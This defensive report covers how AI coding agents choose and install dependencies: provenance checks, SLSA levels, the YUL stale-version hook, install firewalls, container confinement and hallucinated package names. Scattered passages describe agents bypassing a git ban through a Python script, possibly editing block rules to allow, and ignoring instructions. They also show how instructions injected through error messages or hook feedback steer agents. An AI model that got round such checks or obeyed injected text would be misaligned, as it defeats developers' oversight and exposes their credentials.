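The package manager downloads the archive and computes its digest without unpacking it. If the digest differs from the one in the statement's `subject`, the statement describes a different file and the installation stops.

The package manager next verifies the signature and runs the certificate and log checks described above. If they all succeed, the workflow named in the certificate signed this exact statement, but the package manager hasn't yet established that this workflow had anything to do with undici.

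It does so by comparing the repository, workflow, builder and build type with the rule. A naive comparison can fail when a project calls a shared workflow from another repository, because the certificate then names that repository and records where the source came from in a separate field. The branch or tag causes more trouble. A package signed only from release tags has a new identity at every release, so a rule that demands an exact match would reject each update. Santos-Grueiro found that 74 per cent of the sampled PyPI packages with at least two keyless signatures sign this way, compared with 18 per cent on npm. He recommends that the rule specify the repository and workflow file, accept any tag, and keep the branch name for projects that maintain older versions on separate branches.

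Last, the package manager applies the company's policy. It looks up the builder's level, blocks the installation if the level is too low, and does whatever the rule prescribes when there is no provenance at all. The same procedure gives different results for five possible downloads:

| What the agent downloaded | Digest matches | Signature valid | Identity as expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
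| The genuine release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Install |
| The genuine release, altered on a download mirror | No | Yes | Yes | Block |
| An attacker's build from a copy of the repository | Yes | Yes | No | Block |
| A release uploaded by hand, without provenance | No statement | No statement | No statement | Block under this rule |
| Malicious code that went through the project's own workflow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Install |

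The third download shows how little a valid signature proves on its own. An attacker can copy undici's public repository to another account, add malicious code and run the release workflow there. GitHub issues a correct token for the copy, Fulcio issues a correct certificate, and Rekor logs a correct entry. Every cryptographic check passes, and only the account name in the repository path is wrong. An attacker who also has a stolen npm token could publish the result under undici's name. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule against releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones, but it checks only the kind of evidence, not whose it is.

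Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies the same procedure to AI agents themselves. A program running in a Kubernetes cluster (Kubernetes manages containers across many machines) verifies signed agent cards, the documents that describe an agent to other software. It checks the signature against the Fulcio certificate, compares the signer with an expected repository and workflow, and confirms the Rekor entry. An administrator sets the expected identity for all cards or for a particular one.

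The check takes little time. McCann puts npm's own signature check at roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds per package, depending on the network. An installation of 80 packages would take 8 to 40 seconds longer if the checks ran one after another.

### Where the expected values come from

Somebody had to write `nodejs/undici` into the rule. SLSA's *Build* describes three ways to arrive at such values:

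- Trust on first use accepts a package's first version as it comes and raises an alert when a later version's provenance differs.
- The producer can declare the expected values over an authenticated channel, ideally with a safeguard such as requiring two people to approve a change.
- The package name can itself determine the repository, as in the Go language, where a package's name is the location of its source.

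Trust on first use is weakest when an agent adds a package that the project has never used, which is also when the agent needs it most. If the agent has invented the name and an attacker has registered it, the attacker's first release becomes the baseline for all later ones. Looking up the repository on the package's registry page doesn't help, because the attacker filled in that page. A look-alike package can have flawless provenance that leads to its own repository. By its own account, SLSA does not directly address this kind of deception, although a link to the source can support other defences.

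An agent therefore needs to get the expected values from a source other than the package's publisher or its own guesses. A company can keep a list of expected identities for the packages it already uses, and tools such as Cosign and GitHub's command-line program can check a download against an identity on that list. Python's newer lockfile format can also record the publisher. For unfamiliar packages, a person or a catalogue still has to first link the name to a genuine project, so checking provenance there depends on something like the curation it was supposed to replace.

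Santos-Grueiro would have registries do more of the work. A project would declare which workflows may publish its releases and whether maintainers may still upload by hand. The registry would reject uploads that break these rules, and consumers could read the declaration. This would spare each company from compiling its own list, but it wouldn't protect consumers from a break-in at the registry. SLSA notes that only a check by the consumer, or another party outside the registry, covers that case.

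As with catalogues, the agent must not be able to edit the rule. Otherwise, it can change `block` to `allow` when an installation fails.

### What provenance leaves open

A verified provenance statement shows only that a file came from a particular build service, which started from a particular commit and ran a particular workflow. SLSA's examples show that this is enough to detect some attacks. The Great Suspender was a browser extension whose new owner published software that didn't match its public source. According to SLSA, provenance would have identified the source used. In the Codecov incident, attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to a storage site. Users would have detected that too if they had checked the file's provenance.

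Provenance doesn't show that code is harmless or free of ordinary flaws. The build service doesn't check source code for malice, so a publisher who writes malware openly can have it built at L3 with valid provenance. A package with a published vulnerability also verifies as well as its patched successor, so an agent still needs the SBOM and a vulnerability scan to tell them apart.

Build provenance also doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code. It identifies the commit, but one person may have written it and merged it immediately.

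The maintainer's consent is the hardest to establish because anyone with sufficient rights can start a workflow, including an intruder using the maintainer's account. Santos-Grueiro's threat model excludes attackers who control the project's workflow because they can publish with the usual evidence. Attackers published two of the malicious Ultralytics releases through the project's own workflow. Legitimate releases can also lack provenance, as when a maintainer in a hurry publishes a fix by hand.

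Finally, a package's SLSA level doesn't cover its dependencies. An L3 package may rely on dozens of others with no provenance, and SLSA has no level for the whole set. A verifier can check each dependency too, but it will eventually reach something at L0. The specification gives the example of the compiler that compiled the compiler, and concludes that verifiers will almost always need exceptions.

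### When an agent wrote the source

Build provenance has no standard field for authorship. If a coding agent writes a package and a workflow builds it, the provenance records the repository, the commit and the builder, just as it would for code written by a person. A build service could add a custom field for the model's name, but SLSA requires consumers to ignore fields they don't recognise, so ordinary verifiers would ignore it.

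Most records of AI authorship are in the commit message. Some tools append a line that credits the assistant as co-author, but this is plain text that a person or program can add, change or delete before committing. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a tool that added such a line to commits for which the developer had switched AI off. The Linux kernel project uses a separate line that begins with `Assisted-by:` and names the agent and model version. The project forbids agents from adding the sign-off with which a contributor takes responsibility for a change. This convention is clearer, but it still depends on contributors being honest.

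The TODO Group (2026), a network of corporate open-source offices, describes OpenFab, a system that turns a written request into a specification with criteria a machine can check. OpenFab then produces the code, runs the checks and, if they pass, signs an attestation of the whole process. A set number of approvers must accept the change before it merges, which stops the agent from approving its own work and leaves evidence that people took part. The agent's instructions are in a versioned file that reviewers can read alongside the code. A consumer could learn more from this kind of attestation than from a co-author line, though it can't show how carefully the approvers read the change.

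SLSA's source track deals with approval more generally. SLSA's *Source* has four levels, and they apply to a branch of a repository from a stated commit onwards:

- Source L1 requires a version control system.
- Source L2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite, and signed records of who changed what and when.
- Source L3 requires the hosting service to enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches, such as mandatory tests.
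- Source L4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change on those branches.

The specification defines a trusted person as a human. If an agent submits a change under its own account, two people must review it to satisfy L4. If the agent uses its developer's account, the change is attributed to the developer, and only one other person must review it. The same code can therefore get one or two independent human reviews, depending on which account the agent used.

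The specification also lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot" from review, and gives Dependabot as an example. Such a robot must act in explicitly defined contexts and have an identity and code that no single party can influence. A coding agent probably does not qualify, because although its program may be well protected, the text it reads can change what it does, and outsiders write much of that text. An organisation that grants the exemption anyway could reach L4 with agent-written code that no person has read.

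Consumers can't yet rely on the source track as they can on build provenance. SLSA standardises a short summary of a commit's level but leaves the detailed records to each hosting service. A verifier would have to understand every service's format to find out who approved a change.

### What five registries expose

How much of this an agent can use depends on the registry. Santos-Grueiro collected release histories from npm, PyPI, Maven Central (for Java), crates.io and RubyGems. The percentages below are shares of sampled packages that had the item on at least one release, except where the table gives a share of releases:

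| | npm | PyPI | Maven Central | crates.io | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named publisher | 100% (account) | 40% (trusted publisher) | 100% (registered namespace only) | 100% (account) | None |
| Source repository | 86% | 87% | 91% | 94% | 63% |
| Build workflow | 42% | 37% | None | None | None |
| Provenance or similar record | 43% | 40% | None | 13%, without an attestation | None |
| Signature with a long-lived key | 100% (npm's key) | None | 99% (PGP) | None | None |
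| Keyless signature | 43% | 40% | 0.1% of releases | None | 5.9% of releases |

These figures probably make the registries look better than they are. The study included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and one of the three samples behind most of the table favoured frequent, often automated publishers. In his later samples, 51 per cent of popular npm packages carried signed provenance, compared with 26 per cent of packages drawn from the whole registry.

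The rows also differ in what they prove. Without provenance, a repository link is usually just what the publisher entered in the package's description. For a release made through trusted publishing, crates.io reports the repository, workflow run and commit, but it supplies no signed attestation, so the consumer has to trust the registry. Maven Central requires every file to have a PGP signature made with the publisher's own long-lived key. The signature proves little to someone who doesn't know which key to expect. Apache Software Foundation projects publish lists of their keys, which give consumers that information for Apache packages.

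An agent that refused every package without provenance would get little done. More than half of the sampled npm and PyPI packages had never been published with it. The chance that ten packages drawn at random from the popular npm group all have it is about 1 in 800, and a typical installation brings in far more than ten. The agent could install almost no Java, Rust or Ruby packages. A company can therefore require provenance only for packages already published with it, and must handle the rest another way, such as through a curated catalogue or confinement.

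### Signing for the registry

Another limitation of provenance is that it records how a package was built but not which registry delivered it. McCann argues that this omission permits dependency confusion, the attack that hit PyTorch, in which a malicious package has the same name as a legitimate one. The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated the method in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

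Companies defend against this attack by configuring which registry serves which package names. If a setting is missing or a build variable overrides it, the attack succeeds without an error message. The installed files don't show the mistake, and a Sigstore signature wouldn't either, because a signed file is the same on every registry that hosts it.

McCann proposes that registries sign packages after publishers do. The registry checks the publisher's signature, recomputes the hash of the contents, confirms that the publisher may use the name, and adds a signature with its own key. The customer's project file assigns a group of package names to one registry and records the fingerprint of that registry's key. The package manager then requests packages with those names only from that registry, and rejects any without the matching signature. In McCann's own implementation, the median check took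 one to two milliseconds.

He also offers a proof that the attack becomes impossible. It bounds the probability of success by a product:

P(attack) ≤ P(attacker controls the configuration) × P(attacker has the registry's key)

McCann assumes that nobody can steal the key, so the second factor is zero, which makes the product zero. The weak point is the fingerprint, which sits in the same project file as the rule that assigns names to registries. Somebody who can edit that file could assign the names to their own registry and enter its fingerprint, without stealing any key. McCann recommends keeping fingerprints in a separate, protected file, and his bound seems to depend on that step. Coding agents edit project files all the time, so the protected file would have to be one the agent can't write to.

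McCann compares eight package systems and finds none that requires signatures from both publisher and registry and enforces them at installation. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, comes closest, but its registry signatures are optional and its installer doesn't check them by default. McCann lists npm as having no cryptographic identity, but Santos-Grueiro reports that npm signs every release with a registry key. npm may therefore be closer to the proposal than McCann suggests, and would mainly lack a package-manager rule tying a company's internal names to a particular key.

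The design comes from McCann's own company, and no major registry has adopted it. It also would not protect against a package that an attacker registers on the public registry under a name the agent invented, because the signature would correctly show that the package came from that registry.

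## The case for checking and confining each installation

A catalogue has gaps, and a malicious release can carry valid signatures and provenance. A third group therefore relies less on where software came from. It argues that each dependency should go through a check that the model can't skip before any of its code runs, and that installation should take place where malicious code could steal or damage little. Vyskočil and colleagues take confinement furthest. They treat the model, the code it produces and any instructions hidden in the text it reads as untrusted, and they limit what all three can reach.

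### Written instructions and hooks

The easiest rule to add is a sentence in the instruction file that an agent reads before it starts work. A guide by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) offers sample instructions to "prefer the latest stable release", add no dependencies that may be malicious or hallucinated, and identify container images by digest.

OpenSSF describes its goal as influencing the AI's behaviour, and a written instruction can't do more than that. It can't stop the agent from typing an old version number from memory. Long instructions can also do harm, and OpenSSF's guide warns that irrelevant ones make an assistant more likely to produce unnecessary or even incorrect code. *An AI skill for skeptical dependency management* (Nesbitt, 2026) saves space by putting detailed advice into a skill, which the agent loads when it decides that its task involves dependencies.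 The model then has to recognise when it needs the advice as well as follow it. Vyskočil and colleagues write that agents sometimes disobey an explicit instruction, apologise, and disobey it again shortly afterwards, though they give no counts.

A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop, whether or not the model follows its instructions. For instance, before Claude Code carries out a tool call, it passes the details to the hook, which can reject the call. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the harness then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. The agent can correct the call and try again. If the hook returns no decision, the usual permission rules still apply.

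A hook covers only the actions it is registered for. One of Anthropic's sample hooks rejects changes to a JavaScript lockfile, but it runs only when the agent uses the tools for editing and writing files. An agent that changed the lockfile with a shell command would not trigger it. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by calling git from a Python script. A hook that crashes may also let the action through, unless its owner has configured it to block on failure. The hook's settings have to be stored where the agent can't edit them.

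Some products check a package and let the agent decide what to do with the results. In *You need dependency checks in your AI coding workflow*, Carlsen-Phelan describes a tool from the code-analysis company Sonar that gives the agent data on a package's vulnerabilities, malware and licence before it edits the manifest. A separate hook scans the project before each git commit, but by then the agent may already have installed and run the package.

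### YUL, a hook for stale versions

The most thorough test of a dependency hook comes from Sharma and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Their tool, YUL, rejects stale dependencies, meaning declarations that don't admit the package's latest release. It works in six steps:

1. A developer gives the agent a task. The agent decides that it needs a library and tries to write it into a manifest.
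2. YUL intercepts the write before it reaches the disk and extracts the dependencies.
3. YUL looks up the latest stable release of each one in its registry.
4. If a dependency is stale or doesn't exist, YUL blocks the write and returns a message with the correction.
5. The agent reads the message and tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt in the same way.
6. Once every dependency passes, YUL lets the write through.

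The rule treats exact versions and ranges differently:

| What the agent declares | Latest release | YUL's response |
|---|---|---|
| `numpy==1.26.4` | 2.5.4 | Blocks, and suggests 2.5.4 |
| `pandas<3` | 3.0.6 | Blocks, and suggests a range that starts at 3.0.6 |
| `pandas>=2` | 3.0.6 | Allows, because the range admits the latest release |
| A package that isn't in the registry | None | Blocks, and asks for a real package |

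YUL also checks any version that the agent specifies in a package-manager command. A command without a version passes, because the package manager will fetch the latest release. An earlier version of YUL, which KTH tested in August 2026, ignored version ranges and would have let `pandas<3` through.

Update bots such as Dependabot also look for stale dependencies, but only after somebody has pushed the code to a repository. An agent may have built and run the project many times by then. YUL is meant to cover the period before the push.

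Sharma and colleagues took the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems: Maven (for Java), GitHub Actions, PyPI, npm, Go and Cargo (for Rust). For each package, they had a coding agent write a one-line request that called for the package's function without mentioning any dependency, and then reviewed the requests by hand. The request for NumPy, for example, asked for a project that does "heavy numerical array and matrix computations". Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted all 60 tasks three times with YUL and three times without it, for a total of 720 runs.

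A run counted as valid if the agent declared the expected package. In most of the invalid runs, the agent wrote the feature itself. Without YUL, Opus declared a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29 per cent) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39 per cent).

With YUL installed, the agents' first attempts were about as often stale, in 42 of 144 Opus runs and 54 of 148 DeepSeek runs. (That the counts match those without YUL is a coincidence.) But 39 of those 42 Opus runs and 52 of those 54 DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release after YUL had rejected the first attempt. The results varied widely by ecosystem:

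| Ecosystem | Opus: stale without YUL | Opus: corrected with YUL | DeepSeek: stale without YUL | DeepSeek: corrected with YUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 19 of 30 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 23 | 1 of 1 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | None stale | 0 of 8 | None stale |
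| PyPI | 0 of 21 | None stale | 0 of 23 | None stale |

GitHub Actions accounts for more than half of the stale runs. Leaving it out lowers the stale share to 10 per cent for Opus and 22 per cent for DeepSeek, so the overall percentages depend heavily on giving each ecosystem ten tasks. For actions, YUL suggests the exact commit of the latest release, so the agents also replaced a movable tag with a fixed reference, an improvement that the count of stale versions doesn't show.

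In Maven, the two agents differed mainly in how often they looked versions up. Opus queried Maven Central before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. DeepSeek mostly looked up only the version of Spring Boot, a web framework, and filled in library versions from memory. Lookups didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service with an outdated index, and in another run it found the latest release of a database driver, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose a much older one "for predictability".

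Some stale versions were sensible choices. Both agents declared an old release of a Go library because newer releases needed a later version of Go than the machine had. They also chose old versions of the Kotlin programming language for a project that had to run on Java 7. YUL's rule has no exception for such cases.

### Where YUL failed

Sharma and colleagues say their design guarantees that no dependencies are stale. That claim is too strong for the tool they tested, because five stale runs didn't end on the latest release. In two Opus runs, the agent declared a dependency in a part of the Cargo manifest that applies only to one type of machine, and YUL doesn't read that part. In a third, Opus kept an older release for compatibility.

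The two DeepSeek failures arose because YUL often suggested releases that came out after the model's training data ended. The model's reasoning sometimes flagged these suggestions as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to make a model follow an outsider's instructions. This happened in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in 2 Maven runs. In some runs, the model checked the suggested commits against GitHub's official tags and then accepted them. In one, it rejected a correct suggestion on the grounds that "v7 doesn't exist".

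The suspicion has some basis. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists crafted error messages among the ways to inject instructions into a coding agent, and OpenCode delivered YUL's correction as an error from the file-writing tool, without saying that it came from YUL. Claude Code attributes such messages to a hook, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. The suspicion never appeared in Opus's output, but the experiment changed the model and the harness together, so it can't show which made the difference. When a harness presents hook feedback as coming from the user, hook authors also become responsible for keeping untrusted text out of it. If a hook copied text from a package's description into its message, an attacker could use that description to give the model instructions that it would treat as the user's.

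Sharma and colleagues also simulated an injection by asking Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without consulting the registry. The agent complied, and YUL blocked the edit. But if an attacker had registered the name, YUL would have accepted the package's latest release, because the rule tests age and existence and can't detect malware. Whether the latest release is the right target is a separate dispute. Bagmar and Saraf built a different hook that checks pip commands for suspicious names, untrusted sources and known vulnerabilities.

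The experiment measured which version the agent declared, not whether the finished projects worked with the newer versions or had fewer vulnerabilities. Even when a declared range includes the latest release, the package manager may install an older one, for instance because a lockfile specifies it. YUL can't reliably read manifests that are programs, such as Python's older `setup.py`, and it doesn't check the base image in a Dockerfile, which Sharma and colleagues leave to future work.

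### Guards on the download

YUL reads what a manifest declares, but most of the packages an agent installs are transitive dependencies. Install-time guards such as Socket Firewall catch these by checking every file the package manager tries to download. In Socket Firewall's free version, the developer or agent puts `sfw` before the usual command, as in `sfw npm install`. According to Socket, the company behind it, the tool then starts a temporary proxy that handles all the package manager's requests. The proxy looks up each requested package's name and version in Socket's database, then either forwards the request or blocks it before the package reaches the disk.

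Safe Chain, from the security company Aikido, also uses a local proxy. It checks npm and PyPI downloads against Aikido's own malware list and enforces a minimum release age that differs by ecosystem. Aikido introduced a 24-hour minimum because every major incident it flagged that year involved newly published malicious versions. Datadog's open-source guard inspects the pip or npm command instead of the traffic. It blocks packages known to be malicious and lets the user decide whether to install those with known vulnerabilities, though in an unattended session the agent may make that decision.

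A firewall can check only the packages that are downloaded through it. sammai points out in *Setting Up Socket Firewall Before the Next Supply Chain Attack* that people forget to type the prefix that runs an install command through the firewall, and that "LLM agents forget faster". The firewall also doesn't inspect packages that are already in the local cache, because they aren't downloaded again. The free version of Socket Firewall works only with public registries, so it doesn't suit a company whose agents use a private one. The paid version supports private registries and can run as a permanent proxy for a whole organisation. The programming platform Replit has built Socket's check into its service, and Replit's *Package Firewall* states that install commands pass through it whether the user or the agent runs them. This makes the check harder to skip, because the agent doesn't have to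 remember a prefix.

The other weakness is that a list of known malware helps only after somebody has identified the malware. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* says npm usually removes compromised versions within hours. On 14 July 2026, attackers published five malicious releases of packages belonging to AsyncAPI, a standard for describing message-based interfaces. Microsoft (2026) observed the first download of one of them 19 minutes after publication. A guard that blocked only confirmed malware would probably have allowed that download. Socket also uses automated analysis to find new threats, but its free version only warns about the packages flagged this way and does not block them.

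### Turning off install scripts

A package manager can refuse to run any code during installation, which works against new malware as well as old. npm 12 does this by default, and pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, has done so since version 10. npm 12 also refuses dependencies from git repositories or web addresses unless the user allows them. According to GitHub, before this change a git dependency could replace the git program that npm called and run code even with scripts turned off.

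Blocking install scripts affects few npm packages, but some of them are popular. Only 2.2 per cent of npm packages declare install scripts, according to a figure cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). In *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, Gooding (2026) names image and database libraries that compile code during installation, and testing tools that download a browser.

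npm 12 skips any script that nobody has approved, prints a warning and reports success. A library that needed compiling then fails when the program loads it. An agent will probably see this failure in its own tests, and the quickest fix is to approve the script. Gooding notes that npm's approval tool lists the packages with scripts and the command each one runs, but doesn't show which files a script reads or whether it connects to the network. npm stores the approval in `package.json`, a manifest that agents edit often. So the new default stops scripts from running unnoticed, but an agent with free access to the manifest can turn them back on. A company could protect the list of approved scripts with a hook or a mandatory review, and it can also turn on a stricter setting that treats a skipped script as an error.

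Blocking code at installation would have stopped most of the malware researchers have found on PyPI. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 malicious packages newly discovered over three months, all of which PyPI confirmed and removed. Of these, 94.4 per cent attacked during installation, 4.2 per cent when a program imported the package, and the rest when a program used it. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) examined 370 Python packages and found 155 cases of install-time execution and 25 of import-time execution.

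These figures come from a period when attackers could expect installation to run their code. GitHub says they preferred install scripts because waiting for somebody to use the package would have slowed the spread. They can easily change their method. After testing npm 12, the security company Checkmarx warned that attackers may move their code to the part of a package that runs on import. The AsyncAPI releases, which appeared a week after npm 12, declared no install scripts and ran their code as soon as a program imported them. Microsoft told users not to rely on disabling install scripts against this attack. The timing doesn't prove that npm 12 caused the change, since earlier attacks had also used imports.

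### Installing where there is little to steal

Confinement is the fallback for code that gets past every check. The agent works in a disposable environment, a container or a small virtual machine, and anything it installs can reach only what is inside. Vyskočil and colleagues first assumed that a container would be enough. They soon added more safeguards, because an agent also needs a network connection, a login to its model provider and a repository for its code. Terok, their open-source tool, has four:

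- Each task runs in its own container, separate from the developer's files and from other tasks.
- A firewall refuses all outbound connections except those on a list. When the agent tries to reach another address, the developer gets a notification and can allow or refuse it.
- A vault keeps passwords and access keys outside the container. When a program in the container contacts an approved service, a proxy adds the real key to the request on the way out.
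- The agent pushes its code to a local copy of the repository. The developer reviews the result there and forwards it to the real one.

In the web-service example from the opening section, suppose one of the two packages is malicious and runs when the agent tests its code. On an ordinary laptop, it could copy the developer's login keys and send them to an attacker. In the container, it would have access to the project but no keys, and the firewall would block its connection to the attacker. The AsyncAPI malware also set itself up to start again whenever the user logged in. Deleting a disposable container removes that change.

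The firewall can also support a catalogue by making the approved registry the only one the agent can reach. A misconfigured pip then can't download from PyPI, and the agent can't fix a failed build by installing packages from outside the catalogue. Chainguard's plugin for Cursor lacks this network-level block.

This kind of confinement has several gaps. Vyskočil and colleagues present a design and a working tool, but no trials against attacks. They leave container escapes, a compromised host machine and a dishonest model provider out of scope. Malicious code may also misuse the connections that the firewall allows. It can't read the key for the model provider, but it may be able to send requests to which the proxy adds the key, and it could send data out through any approved site that accepts uploads. Developers who get many notifications may start to allow every address, just as Vyskočil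 and colleagues expect them to approve every command.

Old caches can undo the protection too. After the AsyncAPI attack, Microsoft advised organisations to clear their package caches and rebuild shared base images so that later jobs wouldn't inherit the malicious files. Packages are also installed outside containers. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* says that its teams tend to run applications in containers with few credentials, but developers often install the same packages on their own machines so that their editors can analyse the code. Those machines may hold far more credentials. Automated workflows run in a separate environment, which may also lack protection. When GitHub described its network firewall for Actions, the preview only logged outbound traffic, and GitHub planned to add blocking later.

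### Code that runs with the finished program

The measures above protect the environment where the agent works. If a malicious package does nothing suspicious there, the agent's tests pass, and the build copies the package into the finished image. The service then starts with a database password, a network connection and real users' data, none of which were available in the disposable environment.

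Vyskočil and colleagues rely on the developer's review to stop malicious code before it leaves the local repository. They admit that this is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent hides what it is doing. The review is even weaker for dependencies, because the developer sees a new line in the manifest and a hash in the lockfile, but the package's own code is usually not part of the change.

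In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, about three of the 219 malicious packages (1.4 per cent) attacked only when a program used them. Such packages are probably harder to find than those that attack immediately, so the true share may be higher.

A company can also confine the finished service by giving it few credentials and a short list of permitted connections. But the service needs some access to do its work, and a malicious package loaded into the same program generally has the same access. Limits on outbound connections may stop the package from sending customer records to an unknown address, but not from changing those records in a database the service is allowed to edit.

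## Do agents still invent package names, and do attackers register them?

A catalogue, a provenance check and an install-time guard must each handle requests for packages that nobody has published. Language models produce such requests because they predict package names the way they predict any other text, and a name can fit a project's naming pattern even when no such package exists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) includes an answer in which Claude Haiku 4.5 imported two packages under the name of OpenTelemetry, a monitoring project, one of which, `@opentelemetry/auto`, does not exist.

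Outsiders can't register that name, because its prefix belongs to the project. Most invented names have no such protection. An attacker can ask a model programming questions, collect the package names in its answers that are missing from the registry, and publish malware under them. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. Churilov estimates that a search as large as his would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

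Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it on Mastodon, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The word plays on "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelt names. In slopsquatting, the AI makes the mistake instead of the person typing, as Park explains in *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro.

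### The 2024 baseline

Most later work starts from the figures in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which won a distinguished paper award at USENIX Security 2025. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half the tasks were Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code or the task required. They compared these names with the full PyPI and npm package lists from January 2024.

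Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7 per cent named packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent.

An invented package name is useful to an attacker mainly if a model produces it repeatedly. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43 per cent of the prompts and in none for 39 per cent. An attacker can easily find the persistent names by running the same prompt repeatedly. But 81 per cent of the distinct names came from only one of the models tested, so registering a typical name would reach only that model's users.

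Most of the invented Python names weren't misspellings of real packages. Only 13.4 per cent were within two characters of a real Python package name, so a filter for look-alikes would miss the majority. Another 8.7 per cent were the names of real JavaScript packages.

### What changed by 2026

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November 2026 he published a fourth version of his paper with corrected figures:

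| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
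| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of package mentions that are invented but the lowest share of answers that contain an invented package, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Every model now invents packages more often for Python than for JavaScript, whereas in 2024 the rate was higher for JavaScript.

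Churilov concludes that the 2026 models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models did in 2024. The percentages match, but they are less comparable than they look. Churilov counted install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues rejected import statements as evidence and asked the models for package lists. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

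He also finds that open models have caught up, but he tested only one, DeepSeek V3.2. Small open models still invent names often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters directly for lists of useful packages and measured an average hallucination rate of 29.7 per cent.

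### Why the earlier figures were too high

The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave invention rates of 4.62 to 6.10 per cent and listed 127 names that all five models had invented. They compared each name with package lists from 2025, so they counted a package published between then and the experiment as an invention. For the fourth version, he queried the live registries. He counted a name as missing only if neither of two separate lookup services for that registry found it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also checked when each existing package had first appeared, because if somebody registered a name after a model suggested it, the model had still invented it.

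The new checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 came from correct Python code in which the earlier versions had mistaken import names for package names. The two can differ. For example, programmers install `scikit-learn` but import `sklearn`. Another 51 mentions referred to packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The remaining 12 were unclear cases and a spelling variant.

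Some errors probably remain. Churilov removed import names using a list of about 1,157 known cases, so he still counts rarer ones as inventions. But he recognised only the basic pip and npm install commands and missed names in requirements files.

Djire and colleagues found a related error in earlier evaluations, which had counted modules that come with the language, such as Python's `math`, as invented packages. In their own Python data, this error would have raised the rate of invented packages by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for it and found no such modules among his candidates.

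The list of package names that all five models invented shrank to 104, of which 88 are Python names and 16 are JavaScript names. By Churilov's counts, these make up less than 5 per cent of the distinct invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42 per cent. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four model providers at once.

### Who registers the names

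Churilov privately sent his list to PyPI's security team and to Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day he accidentally published it in his own code repository, where it stayed until November. He used the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, and chose his method before looking at the results.

Of the 2,282 names that didn't exist when the models produced them, 25 had been registered by November, or 1.1 per cent in about six months. The share was almost the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). Churilov's main test compared 87 published names with 101 similar names that exactly four of the five models had invented. None of the published names in that test had been registered, and 2 of the others had.

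The groups are so small that the test can rule out only a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations to 2.5 points more, so it includes a rise from 1 to 3 per cent, which would triple an attacker's activity. Churilov calculates that his study had a good chance of detecting a rise only if the share reached about 10.5 per cent. The list may also have had few readers, since the archived copy had 20 recorded downloads.

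One of the 25 registrations contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty packages. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the remaining 22, so more than one may have contained malware. He also can't tell attackers from researchers who register names so that attackers can't.

If 2 to 3 per cent of answers contain an invented package name, and someone has since registered 1 per cent of those names, then roughly one answer in 3,000 to 5,000 contains one of the registered names. Most of those packages may be harmless. But the estimate assumes that people register names at random, and a competent attacker would pick the ones that models suggest most often.

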